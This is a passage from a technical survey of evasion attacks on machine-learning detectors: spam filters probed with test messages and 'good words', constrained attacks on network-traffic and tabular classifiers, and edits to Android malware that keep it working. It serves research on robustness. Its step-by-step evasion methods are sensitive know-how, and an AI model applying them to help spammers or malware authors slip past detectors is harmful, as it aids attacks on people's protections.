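The attacker's gain can also depend on which version of an attack gets through. *Adversarial classification*, the 2018 paper, mentions fraudsters who find that one huge transaction attracts attention and make smaller ones more often. Suppose a bank blocks a payment of £900 but allows payments of £300, and each payment costs the thief £20 to arrange. Three small payments leave the thief with £840. If the bank blocks the thief after the first payment, the thief has £280. Both attacks evade the detector, so they would count equally in a success rate.

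### Finding a cheap evasion by sending test messages

Spammers can rarely read a filter's weights, but they can open an account that the filter protects and see which of their messages arrive. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how close to the cheapest evasion a spammer could get in this way. Their cost function is

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^0|,$$

where $x^0$ is the email that makes the best sales pitch and $a_i$ is the price of changing feature $i$. They expect the price of removing the product's name to be higher than that of removing most other words.

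They prove results for linear classifiers, which score inputs the way the six-word filter does. If the features can take any numerical value, the spammer can get arbitrarily close to the minimum cost, using a number of test messages that grows only polynomially with the number of features. The spammer starts from a message near the threshold and changes one feature at a time until the verdict flips, which reveals that feature's approximate weight. The spammer then needs to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, because lowering the score by the same amount with any other feature would cost more.

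Features that record only whether a word is present are harder to handle. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. But if all changes cost the same, the spammer can still find a message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes:

1. Take a legitimate email that the filter passes, and treat it as a heavily changed version of the advert.
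2. Undo any change that the filter will let the spammer undo.
3. Look for two changes that the spammer can replace with a single different one.
4. Repeat until neither step makes the list of changes shorter.

This works because if another message got through with fewer than half as many changes, one of its changes would have to lower the score by more than some pair of the current changes combined. Step 3 would have replaced that pair with the single change.

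However, the guarantee for words depends on every word change having the same cost, and under that assumption the lowest-cost evasion in the six-word example was an advert with no product name. Lowd and Meek make the same assumption in their experiments, where adding or obfuscating a word always costs 1. Their results therefore show how few words a spammer has to change, but not how much the changes would reduce sales.

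They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. A maximum-entropy filter also adds up word weights, but it chooses all the weights together to separate the training messages as well as possible. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the simulated spammer needed a median of 23 changes to get past naive Bayes and 10 to get past maximum entropy. In more than half of the runs that got started, the cost was within 17 percent of the true minimum, and it was never more than 50 percent above it. (In 16 percent of the naive Bayes runs and 28 percent of the maximum-entropy runs, the search failed at the outset because no change to the words in the message body altered the verdict.)

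The median search took 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Using a list of the 1,000 most common words reduced these numbers to 25,000 and 10,000, but required a few more changes per message.

### Good-word attacks

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek also studied a spammer who changes a message only by adding words. They estimated how many added words would get half of the currently blocked spam past each filter.

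In a passive attack, the spammer guesses which words will help without testing them. Adding random dictionary words makes a message look more like spam, since so much spam already contains random words that the filters associate them with spam. Words that are common in ordinary English do help, but the spammer would need between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the words. Words that are common in ordinary text and rare in spam work much better. The best list for naive Bayes came from Reuters news articles, and 112 of its words were enough. The best list for maximum entropy came from old internet newsgroups and required 149 words. The Reuters list would have required 735 words against the maximum-entropy filter.

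In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages. The spammer first makes a message that the filter only just blocks, then adds dictionary words to it one at a time. Any word that gets the message through is a good word. With more testing, the spammer can find the strongest good words by adding another spam-like word to the message and checking which good words still get it through.

| How the spammer finds good words | Words needed against naive Bayes (test messages) | Words needed against maximum entropy (test messages) |
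|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public texts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Tests words until enough of them work | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Tests for the strongest words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum-entropy filter did better than naive Bayes on ordinary spam but worse under active attack. Without an attack, it missed 31 percent fewer spam messages. But it gave a few words very large negative weights, and adding the strongest of them could provide 63 percent of the score reduction needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with only 13 percent for the strongest word against naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek trained a maximum-entropy filter with smaller weights, the spammer needed 60 to 100 percent more words, though still fewer than against naive Bayes.

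Sending test messages also takes resources. Finding the strongest words against naive Bayes saves the spammer 30 words per message but requires almost 59,000 more tests. Lowd and Meek suggest that 100,000 tests would be reasonable for a spammer who wants to get 10 million emails past a filter. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests might be too many.

### Why adding words is cheap

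A reader who wants cheap pills can ignore a paragraph about a meeting at the bottom of the email. Once the spammer has a list of good words, a program can add them to every message with almost no extra effort. A filter might detect long lists of unrelated words, but Lowd and Meek point out that the spammer can search the internet for ordinary paragraphs that contain many of these words and paste those in.

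The spammer makes money through the offer and the link, so deleting them defeats the purpose of the message, however many copies are delivered. Misspelling the product's name does less harm, since some readers will still recognise it, though others will be put off. Adding words can also do some harm, because a thousand extra words make the message much longer and readers might notice that something is odd.

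The spammer's other problem is that good words stop working once the filter has seen them in enough spam. Lowd and Meek added words from a list of 1,000 to each spam message, one at a time, until the message got through or had 100 extra words. With the strongest words, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87 percent less spam than before, and the maximum-entropy filter blocked almost none. They then retrained the filters on 5,000 further messages, including spam with added words, and gave these extra weight. The amount of spam each filter blocked returned to within 1.4 percent of its level before the attack.

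However, Lowd and Meek tested the retrained filters on spam with words from the same list. A real spammer would look for new words, and retraining helps only if the filter can learn faster than the spammer can search. Lowd and Meek assume, and hope, that it can. They also used test results to decide how much weight to give the new messages, which probably makes retraining look a little better than it is.

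### Six deep-learning filters

Naive Bayes was the usual spam filter in 2004. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can tested six neural network filters. Five of them, including an LSTM (a network that reads a message word by word), learned only from the spam collections. The sixth, DistilBERT, is a small language model that had already learned from a large amount of general text.

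The attacker first gives the LSTM filter one word at a time to get each word's spam score, then changes the words with the highest scores. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the six filters on the Enron collection, which combines legitimate emails from employees of the energy company Enron with spam from other sources. The attacks changed 3 percent of the words, and those that altered letters changed 30 percent of the letters in each chosen word. The last column is an inference from what each change does to a message, because the researchers did not check whether the altered emails would still work as spam.

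| Change | Accuracy of the six filters | Does the offer survive? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2–99.1% | Yes |
| Replace words with a token the filter doesn't know | 55.4–88.8% | Probably not |
| Delete words | 65.4–85.7% | Probably not |
| Insert random letters | 63.7–85.4% | If readers can decipher the words |
| Swap neighbouring letters | 72.7–90.1% | Often |
| Replace letters at random | 76.7–90.3% | If readers can decipher the words |
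| Delete letters | 78.9–88.5% | If readers can decipher the words |
| Replace words with synonyms | 93.8–97.4% | Usually |
| Replace words with antonyms | 96.4–98.7% | Probably not |

The attacks that reduce accuracy most would mostly also damage the spammer's message. Deleting the words most typical of spam will often delete the offer. Replacing them with unknown tokens has a similar effect, because a reader would see a meaningless string instead of "pills". Synonyms are much more likely to preserve the offer, though they change the meaning more often than one might expect. They hardly affected the filters, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because many of the chosen words had no synonym and the attack left them unchanged. Antonyms hardly affected the filters either, and a spammer has no reason to change "cheap" to "expensive".

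Attacks that change letters are difficult to judge without asking readers. Hotoğlu and colleagues give the example of changing 30 percent of the letters in "localhost". Swapping letters gives "loclhoast", which a reader could probably work out, but replacing them gives "lswalhomt", which few people would recognise. In the 2026 journal version, they describe changes to letters as causing little change in meaning, which seems right for the first example but not for the second.

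The effect also depends heavily on which words the attacker chooses. When Hotoğlu and colleagues deleted words chosen by attention weights, which reflect how much one of the networks relies on each word, accuracy remained between 90.8 and 96.1 percent. This fits the idea that the larger drops came from removing the words that made the message an advert.

Accuracy is an awkward measure of these attacks because they changed legitimate emails as well as spam. In the sentence tests, for example, adding a sentence from spam to legitimate emails reduced one filter's accuracy to 56 percent. That might help someone who can edit a rival's newsletter and wants it blocked, but a spammer doesn't write other people's emails and gains nothing from having them blocked. Dalvi and colleagues therefore did not let their spammer change legitimate mail.

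A spammer loses little by adding a legitimate sentence to spam, since the offer and the link stay in place. Five of the six filters remained between 91.2 and 98.4 percent accurate under this attack. The results table lists 59.3 percent for the sixth, but the researchers state that all the filters resisted the attack well, so either the figure or the statement must be wrong. One added sentence is also a rather weak test, because adding ten takes a spammer little more effort, and Lowd and Meek's spammer kept adding words until the message got through.

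To test whole paragraphs, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an older language model, write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails. Five of the filters labelled only 32 to 46 percent of them correctly, when calling every message spam would have scored 50 percent. DistilBERT scored 71 percent. The examples of generated spam make an offer and ask the reader to click a link, so they are probably closer to working spam than most of the altered emails are. But they are new messages rather than disguised versions of existing spam, and the prompt asked for an offer that sounded too good to be true, not for a message that would get past a filter. The filters had been trained on the much older Enron emails and may have failed because the new emails were so different in style, which makes their low accuracy better evidence of outdated training data than of evasion.

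The researchers remove links, numbers and punctuation from each email before the filters process it, so none of these tests can show whether an altered message still links to the right place. A spammer has to include some way for the customer to respond, and a filter with access to the link might use it to block the message regardless of the other text. Hotoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to verify that an altered email is still spam, and that changing many words may be impractical for a real attacker.

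### Are the prices just guesses?

One objection to this approach is that nobody has measured the spammer's costs and gains. Dalvi and colleagues chose a gain of 20 for a delivered message and a cost of 1 for an added word, and different numbers would have made a different set of changes feasible. They admit that the spammer and the filter's operator are unlikely to know each other's costs in practice, but argue that each can make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek call it an idealisation to assume that the attacker has a cost for every possible message.

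A rough guess at the costs is sometimes enough. In the six-word example, adding all four office words is the lowest-cost evasion as long as deleting "free" costs more than adding two words and deleting "pills" costs more than adding three, so it doesn't matter whether deleting "pills" costs 50 or 500. Counting changed words is also a guess, because it gives every change the same cost. For spam, equal costs are almost certainly a worse guess than assuming that removing the product's name costs more than adding "regards".

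It is harder to assign a cost to rewording. Suppose the spammer can replace "free" with "complimentary", a word that the six-word filter ignores, at a cost of 1. The lowest-cost evasion is then to make this replacement and add two office words, for a total of 3 instead of 4. Whether 1 is a reasonable cost depends on how many readers respond to the new wording and how long it takes to write. In 2004, rewriting a message usually took a person's time. Hotoğlu and colleagues prompted a language model to write 500 spam emails, so costs based on human labour would now rule out many messages that a spammer could easily produce.

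Wrong cost estimates could also weaken a defence. The spammers in Dalvi and colleagues' experiments faced exactly the costs that the adjusted filter assumed, so the results don't show how well the filter would do if, say, using synonyms cost much less than its designers thought. Retraining a filter on the spam that people actually send doesn't require cost estimates, but the filter can learn about a new trick only after spammers start using it.

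## Rules that tie features together

Assigning a penalty to each change works for spam because almost any combination of words makes a possible email. But many features in a network traffic record depend on one another, so a careless change produces a record of traffic that nobody could have sent.

One response is to write down rules that the features of every real object obey, called domain constraints, and to search only among lists of numbers that satisfy them. If $h_j(x')$ is a number that is above zero when $x'$ breaks rule $j$, the feasibility set is

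$$F(x) = \{\,x' : \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ h_j(x') \le 0 \ \text{ for every rule } j\,\},$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are now lists of features and not real objects. The attraction is speed, since fast numerical attacks such as PGD remain usable with some changes.

### Kinds of rule

Most of this work concerns tabular data, where each row might describe a loan application or a minute of network traffic. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy say that effective attacks on such data are lacking because some features are categories, some can't be changed, and some depend on one another.

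The table gives an example of each common kind of rule. Most of the examples come from *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019), which describes attacks on classifiers of network traffic. The example about permissions is from *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues), and the one about email links is from *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025).

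| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Fixed feature | A malicious app that needs the phone's location can't give up the permission to read it |
| Range | A packet holds at most 1,500 bytes |
| Type | A web page either has an email link (1) or doesn't (0), so 0.5 is impossible |
| One-hot group | A connection has one type, so exactly one of the features that stand for the types is 1 |
| May only grow | The attacker can add connections but can't remove those already made |
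| Linear relation | The fractions of connections that return web pages, images, other content and nothing add up to 1 |
| Nonlinear relation | Average connections per computer equal total connections divided by the number of computers |

Some of these rules apply to every attacker, such as the rule that an average must agree with the total it comes from. Whether a feature is fixed or may only grow depends on the attacker, since someone who controls both ends of a connection can change more than someone who controls one. Limits on a feature's range can be of either kind. The network sets the limit on packet size, but Chernikova and Oprea take several other limits from the lowest and highest values in their training data, and an attacker could go outside those.

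### A total that doesn't add up

Suppose a computer makes 10 connections of 200 bytes each, so the total is 2,000 bytes. A detector calculates the score

$$1.5 - \frac{\text{total bytes}}{1000} + \frac{\text{mean bytes}}{200}$$

and flags the traffic if the score is above 0. The original scores 0.5. An unconstrained attack raises the total to 2,800 and leaves everything else alone, which lowers the score to −0.3.

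| Version | Connections | Mean bytes | Total bytes | Possible? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Attack changes the total alone | 10 | 200 | 2,800 | No | −0.3 |
| Repair recomputes the total | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Repair recomputes the mean | 10 | 280 | 2,800 | Yes | 0.1 |
| Attack adds four connections | 14 | 200 | 2,800 | Yes | −0.3 |

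A repair step that recomputes the total from the other two features gives 10 × 200 = 2,000 and undoes the attack. Keeping the new total and recomputing the mean also fails, because this detector treats a higher mean as suspicious. A tester who tried only these two repairs would record the detector as robust. But an attacker can evade it by adding four ordinary connections, and a search that respects the rule at every step can find that attack.

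### Recomputing the dependent features

FENCE, an attack by Chernikova and Oprea, satisfies the rules throughout the search. Before the attack runs, they sort the dependent features into families and choose one representative feature, such as the number of packets, for each family.

1. Compute the gradient for every feature that the attacker can change, and pick the feature with the largest one.
2. If no rule ties this feature to others, change it alone.
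3. If it belongs to a family, change the family's representative and recompute the other members from it.
4. If the result is too far from the original, halve the change and try again.
5. Repeat until the classifier gives the wrong label or the rounds run out.

One attack was tested on traffic from a Czech university's network that included a botnet, a group of infected computers under a criminal's remote control. The classifier's 756 features give totals, minimums and maximums for the traffic on each port (a number that shows which service a connection is for). The attacker could add connections but not delete any, so the botnet's own traffic continued as before. Of the 397 malicious examples the classifier had caught, 99 percent evaded it with changes within an L2 distance of 16.

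In one example, 12 extra connections were enough. Each consists of 87 packets of 1,292 bytes, which can actually be sent, and its log entry correctly gives the total as 112,404 bytes.

Their other classifier flags malicious web domains, using a company's records of which sites its computers contacted. Here they also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack without any rules. It fooled the classifier 98 percent of the time at an L2 distance of 20, but with impossible numbers. One attacked domain had a single visiting computer, 233.56 connections in total and an average of 59.94 connections per computer. With one computer, the total and the average have to be equal. (Chernikova and Oprea give 233.56 as the correct average. Unless the feature is on some other scale, the list of rules also needs one about whole numbers.)

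After these examples were repaired, only 2 of 412 still fooled the classifier, while FENCE succeeded on 98.3 percent. A version of FENCE that picked features at random reached 91.7 percent, so the choice of feature mattered fairly little on this classifier, but random choice did poorly on the botnet features.

Late repair can work better than this. CaFA, an attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues, also enforces some of its rules only at the end, using a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions. But CaFA first scales each change to the feature's range and keeps the number of changed features small. The solver then alters as few features as it can. In a test on phishing pages, the share of attacked records that were misclassified and satisfied the rules rose from about 78 percent before the repair to about 88 percent after it. The Carlini-Wagner attack had changed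 almost every feature, which left far more to repair.

FENCE's main disadvantage is that someone first has to define the families, choose the representatives and write the code that updates them, although parts of that code can be reused. It then runs fairly quickly. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured 0.95 seconds per botnet example, compared with 0.12 for PGD.

A change can satisfy the arithmetic rules between features and still be impractical. One of FENCE's examples raises a domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge that the attacker would have to register the domain and wait. If the age is in days, the wait is about nine years. Treating the feature as fixed or penalizing the delay would exclude this attack.

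### Penalties and genetic search

A tester can also let the search pass through invalid points and penalise them. C-PGD, which Simonetto and colleagues developed before *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, adds such a penalty to PGD. In outline, it looks for

$$\max_{x'}\ L(\theta,x',y) - w\sum_j \max\big(0,\,h_j(x')\big),$$

within a distance limit, where $L$ is the classifier's loss and $w$ is the weight of the penalty. In the traffic example, the attack that changes the total alone breaks the rule by 800 bytes. The search can reduce the penalty by lowering the total, adding connections or making them larger, and nobody has to decide in advance which feature depends on which.

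The drawback is that a large gain in loss can outweigh a small violation. Even a total that is off by 5 bytes breaks the rule, so the tester has to check every final result and discard the invalid ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared C-PGD with CaFA on data about phishing pages, bank clients and personal incomes. On all three datasets, CaFA more often produced a record that both fooled the classifier and satisfied the rules.

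The same group's other attack, MoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of changed records, produces new ones from them, and selects those that do best on three counts: fooling the classifier, staying close to the original and satisfying the rules. It needs only the classifier's output probabilities, not its gradients. But it's slow. Dyrmishi and colleagues report 36 seconds per malware example, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD and 45.3 seconds for an attack that changes the program itself. At that speed, most of the reason for working with feature lists has gone. (The group later built a benchmark that scores tabular models with and without the rules.)

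### Raising the pressure on broken rules

Choosing the penalty weight is awkward, since a low weight leaves rules broken and a very high one can make the search unstable. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, adjust the pressure on each rule during the search, with a technique called the augmented Lagrangian. They look for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that satisfies every rule and gets the wrong label. The wrong label can be written as one more rule,

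$$h_0(x+\delta) = s(x+\delta) - c \le 0,$$

where $s$ is the classifier's score in favour of the correct label and $c$ is slightly below zero. The objective for a single input is then

$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 + \sum_{j}\Big(\lambda_j \zeta_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho_j \zeta_j^2\Big), \qquad \zeta_j = \max\Big(h_j(x+\delta),\,-\frac{\lambda_j}{\rho_j}\Big).$$

When $x+\delta$ breaks rule $j$, $\zeta_j$ is the size of the violation. Each rule has a multiplier $\lambda_j$, which starts near 0, and a penalty weight $\rho_j$, which starts at 1. In every round, the attack updates the perturbation and then the multipliers:

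$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha \nabla_\delta J, \qquad \lambda_j \leftarrow \lambda_j + \rho_j \zeta_j.$$

At regular intervals it also raises $\rho_j$ for the rules that are still broken, up to a ceiling.

Suppose $\rho_j$ stays at 1 and the perturbed input breaks a rule by 0.5 in the first round and by 0.3 in the second. The multiplier rises to 0.5 and then to 0.8. At the next step, the pressure to satisfy the rule is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. With only the squared penalty, the pressure would be 0.3 and would shrink with the violation, so the search could settle on an input that still slightly breaks the rule. Once the input satisfies a rule by a margin, that rule's multiplier falls back towards zero.

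Nishad and colleagues compared the method with MoEvA2 and PGD on five data sets, with an L2 limit of 0.4. An attack counted as successful only if the result fooled the classifier and satisfied the rules. They tested all the methods at 300 rounds, with a population of 64 for MoEvA2, and at 625 rounds, with a population of 640.

| Data | PGD, small budget | MoEvA2, small budget | Lagrangian, small budget | MoEvA2, large budget | Lagrangian, large budget |
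|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 0.0% | 19.4% | 45.2% | 69.4% | 56.6% |
| Network intrusion | 2.2% | 63.4% | 83.8% | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| Medical devices | 12.6% | 95.2% | 97.8% | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| Water treatment | 32.8% | 89.0% | 91.2% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| Water distribution | 1.0% | 3.8% | 25.6% | 28.0% | 28.8% |

The new Lagrangian method is clearly better when time is short. With the larger budget, MoEvA2 matches it on four data sets and beats it by almost 13 percentage points on loans, so the new method's main benefit is speed. On the intrusion data, a step of the larger search took the Lagrangian method 7.6 milliseconds and MoEvA2 554. The loan results also show that a weak search can make a classifier look more robust than it is. With the same classifier, rules and distance limit, attacks that take account of the rules have success rates ranging from 19.4 to 69.4 percent.

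A second version looks for a single perturbation that works on many inputs. It was trained on 400 records and tested on 3,000 new ones, where it succeeded on 75.4 percent of the medical-device records, 58.3 percent of the intrusion records and 2.9 percent of the loans. These tests started from normal records and tried to get them misclassified. Such an attack might flood an operator with false alarms, but an intruder usually wants malicious records to be classified as normal.

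### Reshaping the distance limit

Erdemir and colleagues don't write rules about relations between features at all. They reshape the norm ball so that it allows larger changes in some directions than in others:

$$F(x) = \{\,x+\delta : \|\Omega\,\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

The matrix $\Omega$ determines how changes to one feature trade off against changes to another. If it is diagonal, each feature has its own limit. Erdemir and colleagues allow larger changes to features that matter more to the classifier's output. They measure this importance by a feature's correlation with the label or by Shapley values, which attribute a share of the prediction to each feature. For Windows malware, they also tried allowing changes only to the features that known attacks affect.

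Another choice of $\Omega$ gives the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how features vary together. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 is a change of L2 size 1.41, and so is raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1. The Mahalanobis distance is 1.03 for the first change and 4.47 for the second, so a limit of 2 would allow only the first.

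Erdemir and colleagues used these reshaped limits in adversarial training and compared the results with those from training on ordinary attacks of about the same average L2 size.

- For Windows malware, they tested the classifiers on altered programs that kept their original function. All the reshaped limits gave better detection than the uniform one. The Mahalanobis limit based on harmless programs came closest to the version that used expert knowledge of the attacks.
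- For malicious PDF files, the detection rate under attack rose from 87.4 percent with uniform training to 92.9 percent with the Mahalanobis limit. An ordinary classifier caught 11.1 percent.
- The credit test used only 155 attacked applications, and the reshaped limits did better at every size of change.
- On Twitter spam accounts, with an average change of 1, detection under one standard attack (DeepFool) rose from 53.2 to 88.8 percent. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack it rose from 52.8 to 61.9 percent.

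However, a ball reshaped to follow correlations allows only smaller changes toward unusual combinations of features, and it can still include impossible ones. Erdemir and colleagues treated all 31 Twitter features as continuous, although 14 of them are integers, so a training example could have a fractional number of followers. The malware results suggest that this may not matter much for training, but it does matter for deciding whether a particular attack could happen.

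### Where the rules come from

The most reliable rules come from the program that computes the features. If its code divides total connections by the number of computers to get an average, the attack has to calculate the average the same way. Other rules come from file formats and network protocols, such as the limit on packet size. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that sorts network traffic features into four groups: those an attacker cannot change, those they can change freely, those that are extremely difficult to change, and those they can change only by recalculating them from related features.

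Other rules need an expert to write them. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that MoEvA2 users have to write their rules as formulas, which typically takes someone who knows the field. Maxime Cordy, one of Simonetto's co-authors, points out in TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* (2022) that the numerical part of an attack can be general, but its rules are tied to one domain. Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud (2025), in *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees*, still found no general technique for adapting an attack to a new kind of constrained table.

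Learning the rules from data would save a lot of effort. Ben-Tov and colleagues use an algorithm that looks for denial constraints, which are combinations of statements about two records that can't all be true together. To allow for errors in the data, they accept a constraint if at most 1 percent of the training records violate it.

The learned rules were tested on records of a bank's clients for completeness, the share of genuine records that satisfy all the rules, and soundness, the share of deliberately corrupted records that the rules reject. Each corrupted record broke one of four hand-written rules. For example, if the bank had never contacted a client before, the outcome of the previous campaign must be "unknown". An older method, Valiant's algorithm, was also tested.

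| Learned rules | Number of rules | Genuine records accepted | Corrupted records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, best balance | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, largest set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

A missing rule admits impossible inputs. Under Valiant's rules, an attack with contradictory features that the hand-written rules forbid could still pass as valid more than 90 percent of the time. A false rule excludes realistic inputs. The best-balanced set of rules rejects 11.7 percent of genuine clients, so a tester who relies on it would also discard attacks that look like those clients, and would overestimate the classifier's robustness.

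Even some of the hand-written rules are not always true. One requires students to be single and no older than 35. It holds for 99.8 percent of the records, but a student can be married and 40. Another requires administrative staff to have a secondary education. It holds for every record, but it would wrongly treat an applicant with a degree and an office job as invalid. The soundness figures therefore partly measure how well the algorithm reproduces patterns among one bank's customers.

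Nishad and colleagues learn a different kind of rule, a weighted sum of the features that is close to zero in every normal record. Such a sum can reveal, for example, that two sensors always move together. An attacked record satisfies the rule if its sum is no more than one standard deviation above the normal average. In the two water systems, the sum was higher on average for anomalous records (0.17 or 0.23) than for normal ones (about 0.01).

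But it is the only rule they check for these systems, which have 51 and 123 sensors and actuators. The success rate of about 90 percent for water treatment shows that an attack can fool the classifier and keep this sum low, but not that pumps, valves and tanks could ever produce the readings. The threshold is also oddly strict, because about 16 percent of genuine normal records would fail the test if the sums followed a normal distribution.

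### From valid numbers to a real object

Rules are easiest to justify when the features are simple statistics of records that the attacker can add to. In the botnet attack, for example, Chernikova and Oprea can turn the output into a list of connections. A program can also check rules on every candidate in a long search, which would be impractical for human judges. Rules can be the only option when the original objects are unavailable. Chernikova and Oprea had no access to the raw traffic behind their domain classifier, and Erdemir and colleagues note that it's difficult to collect a representative set of malware files.

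Phishing pages were harder. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 real ones and tried to edit them by hand to match the output of each attack. With the best attack, they could build a page that still fooled the detector in up to about 55 percent of cases. Adding the learned rules brought no improvement over only keeping the number of changed features small. The algorithm had found coarse rules, such as that a web address can't contain more digits than characters, but had missed finer relations between the proportions of different kinds of links. For example, if all the links on a page are empty, 20 percent of them can't lead to other sites.

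In defining these attacks, Dyrmishi and colleagues state that the results correspond to real objects only if the rules capture every constraint in the domain. This is hard to achieve even for simple arithmetic. One of Chernikova and Oprea's rules requires an average to lie between the minimum and the maximum. Suppose an attack produces a record of three connections with a minimum of 100 bytes, a maximum of 300 and a total of 800. The average is about 267, so the record satisfies the rule. But anyone who tried to write out the three connections would find that they can't exist. One must have 100 bytes and another 300, which leaves 400 for the third, more than the maximum.

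## Malware detectors: the changed file must still work

If a tester edits a real object and then computes its features, those features must be possible, because the edited object has them. Many malware researchers therefore count an evasion only if the attack produces an actual file that still does its harm. They regard a list of feature values that fools the detector as at best a plan for such a file. An attack that changes the object itself is usually called a problem-space attack.

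One reason to require working files is that defenders may otherwise prepare for the wrong attacks. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, 2022) found that Android malware detectors retrained on feature lists altered by attacks did less well, or failed completely, against attacks that changed the apps themselves.

### Why a list of features is not a program

Much of this research concerns Drebin, a detector for Android apps. Each of its features records whether an app contains a particular component, such as a permission, a web address or an Activity (the code behind one screen of the app). Like the six-word spam filter, Drebin adds up the weights of the components that are present and flags the app if the total is above 0. An attacker who knows the weights can quickly work out which features to switch on, but making an app that has them is harder.

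As with emails, the list of features doesn't determine the object. It doesn't show where in an app's code a new component should go, or what else the component needs. Gradients also help less than they do with images. PGD depends on knowing how the loss responds to a small change, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, but an app either has a permission or doesn't. In mathematical terms, the feature mapping $\varphi$ is neither invertible nor differentiable.

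Researchers can work around this by planning a change to the features and then looking for edits to the file that come close to producing it. They can also start from the file, make edits more or less at random, and keep the ones that lower the detector's score. Some researchers combine the two methods.

An edit often changes more than the intended feature. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that tried to add a single web address to a malicious app. The attack copied the code containing the address from a harmless app. That code referred to other code, so the attack had to add that as well, including a dummy version of the part of Android that gives access to a phone's identity. This addition might make a detector that treats such access as suspicious more likely to flag the app.

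### Four limits on the attacker

Pierazzi and colleagues describe problem-space attacks with four kinds of constraint. The available transformations are the edits the attacker can make, such as adding code but not deleting any. Preserved semantics means that the edited object passes tests that check whether it still behaves as before. Plausibility means that a person inspecting the object would find nothing odd about it. Robustness to preprocessing means that the attack survives any automatic cleaning before classification, such as filtering noise out of a recording or deleting code that never runs. In the extended journal version, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) replace this last constraint with "absent artifacts", which emphasizes the traces an attack leaves behind.

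If $x$ is again a real object, and $T(x)$ is the result of applying a sequence of edits $T$ to it, the feasibility set is

$$F(x) = \{\,T(x) : T \in \mathcal{T},\ \ \tau(T(x)) = \tau(x),\ \ \pi(T(x)) = 1,\ \ A(T(x)) = T(x)\,\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ contains every sequence of available edits. The conditions must hold for every behaviour test $\tau$, every plausibility check $\pi$ (which gives 1 for a pass) and every preprocessing step $A$. As before, the attacker looks for the member of $F(x)$ with the lowest score $g(\varphi(x'))$.

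Read literally, the preprocessing condition is stricter than an attack requires. Compressing a photograph slightly changes many of its pixels, so $A(T(x))$ differs from $T(x)$, but the attack still succeeds if the classifier mislabels the compressed photograph.

Pierazzi and colleagues also use the four constraints to compare attacks on different kinds of object. The table compares the usual attack on photographs with their own attack on Android apps.

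| Constraint | Small changes to a photograph | The Android attack |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Set any pixel to any valid value | Add code taken from harmless apps |
| Preserved semantics | A limit on distance | The added code never runs |
| Plausibility | The same limit on distance | The added code comes from real apps, and the finished app installs and starts |
| Robustness to preprocessing | None considered | The added code survives a search for redundant code |

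For photographs, a single limit on the size of the change is meant to keep the picture showing the same thing and to keep anyone from noticing the change. For apps, working correctly and going unnoticed are separate constraints, because an app with a thousand pieces of useless code might work perfectly and still look very strange to an analyst.

### What side effects do to a planned attack

Suppose a program scores 1.2 with a detector that flags anything above 0. The attacker plans to add components with a total weight of −1.5, which should lower the score to −0.3. But the components need supporting code, whose features add 0.5. The finished file scores 0.2, so the detector still flags it.

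Pierazzi and colleagues call these additional changes side-effect features. If $\delta$ is the planned change to the features and $\eta$ is the side effect, the finished file has the features

$$\varphi(T(x)) = \varphi(x) + \delta + \eta.$$

The attacker doesn't choose $\eta$ to fool the detector, so $\eta$ can raise or lower the score. It can also vary between programs. If another program that scores 1.2 already contains most of the supporting code, $\eta$ might add only 0.1 for the same insertion. The final score would then be −0.2, and the program would evade detection.

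An attacker can allow for this by aiming for a lower score. A planned change of −2.1 would bring the score to −0.9, or to −0.4 in the finished file if the side effects still add 0.5. But aiming lower can increase the side effects, because more components usually need more supporting code. This is one reason attacks in this field often have a low-confidence version, which stops as soon as the score is below 0, and a high-confidence version, which continues well past that point.

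### What a search over feature lists can prove

Searching over lists of features is much faster than building and testing files. Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about when the results of such a search also hold for real files. Let $\Omega$ be the set of feature changes that the tester allows.

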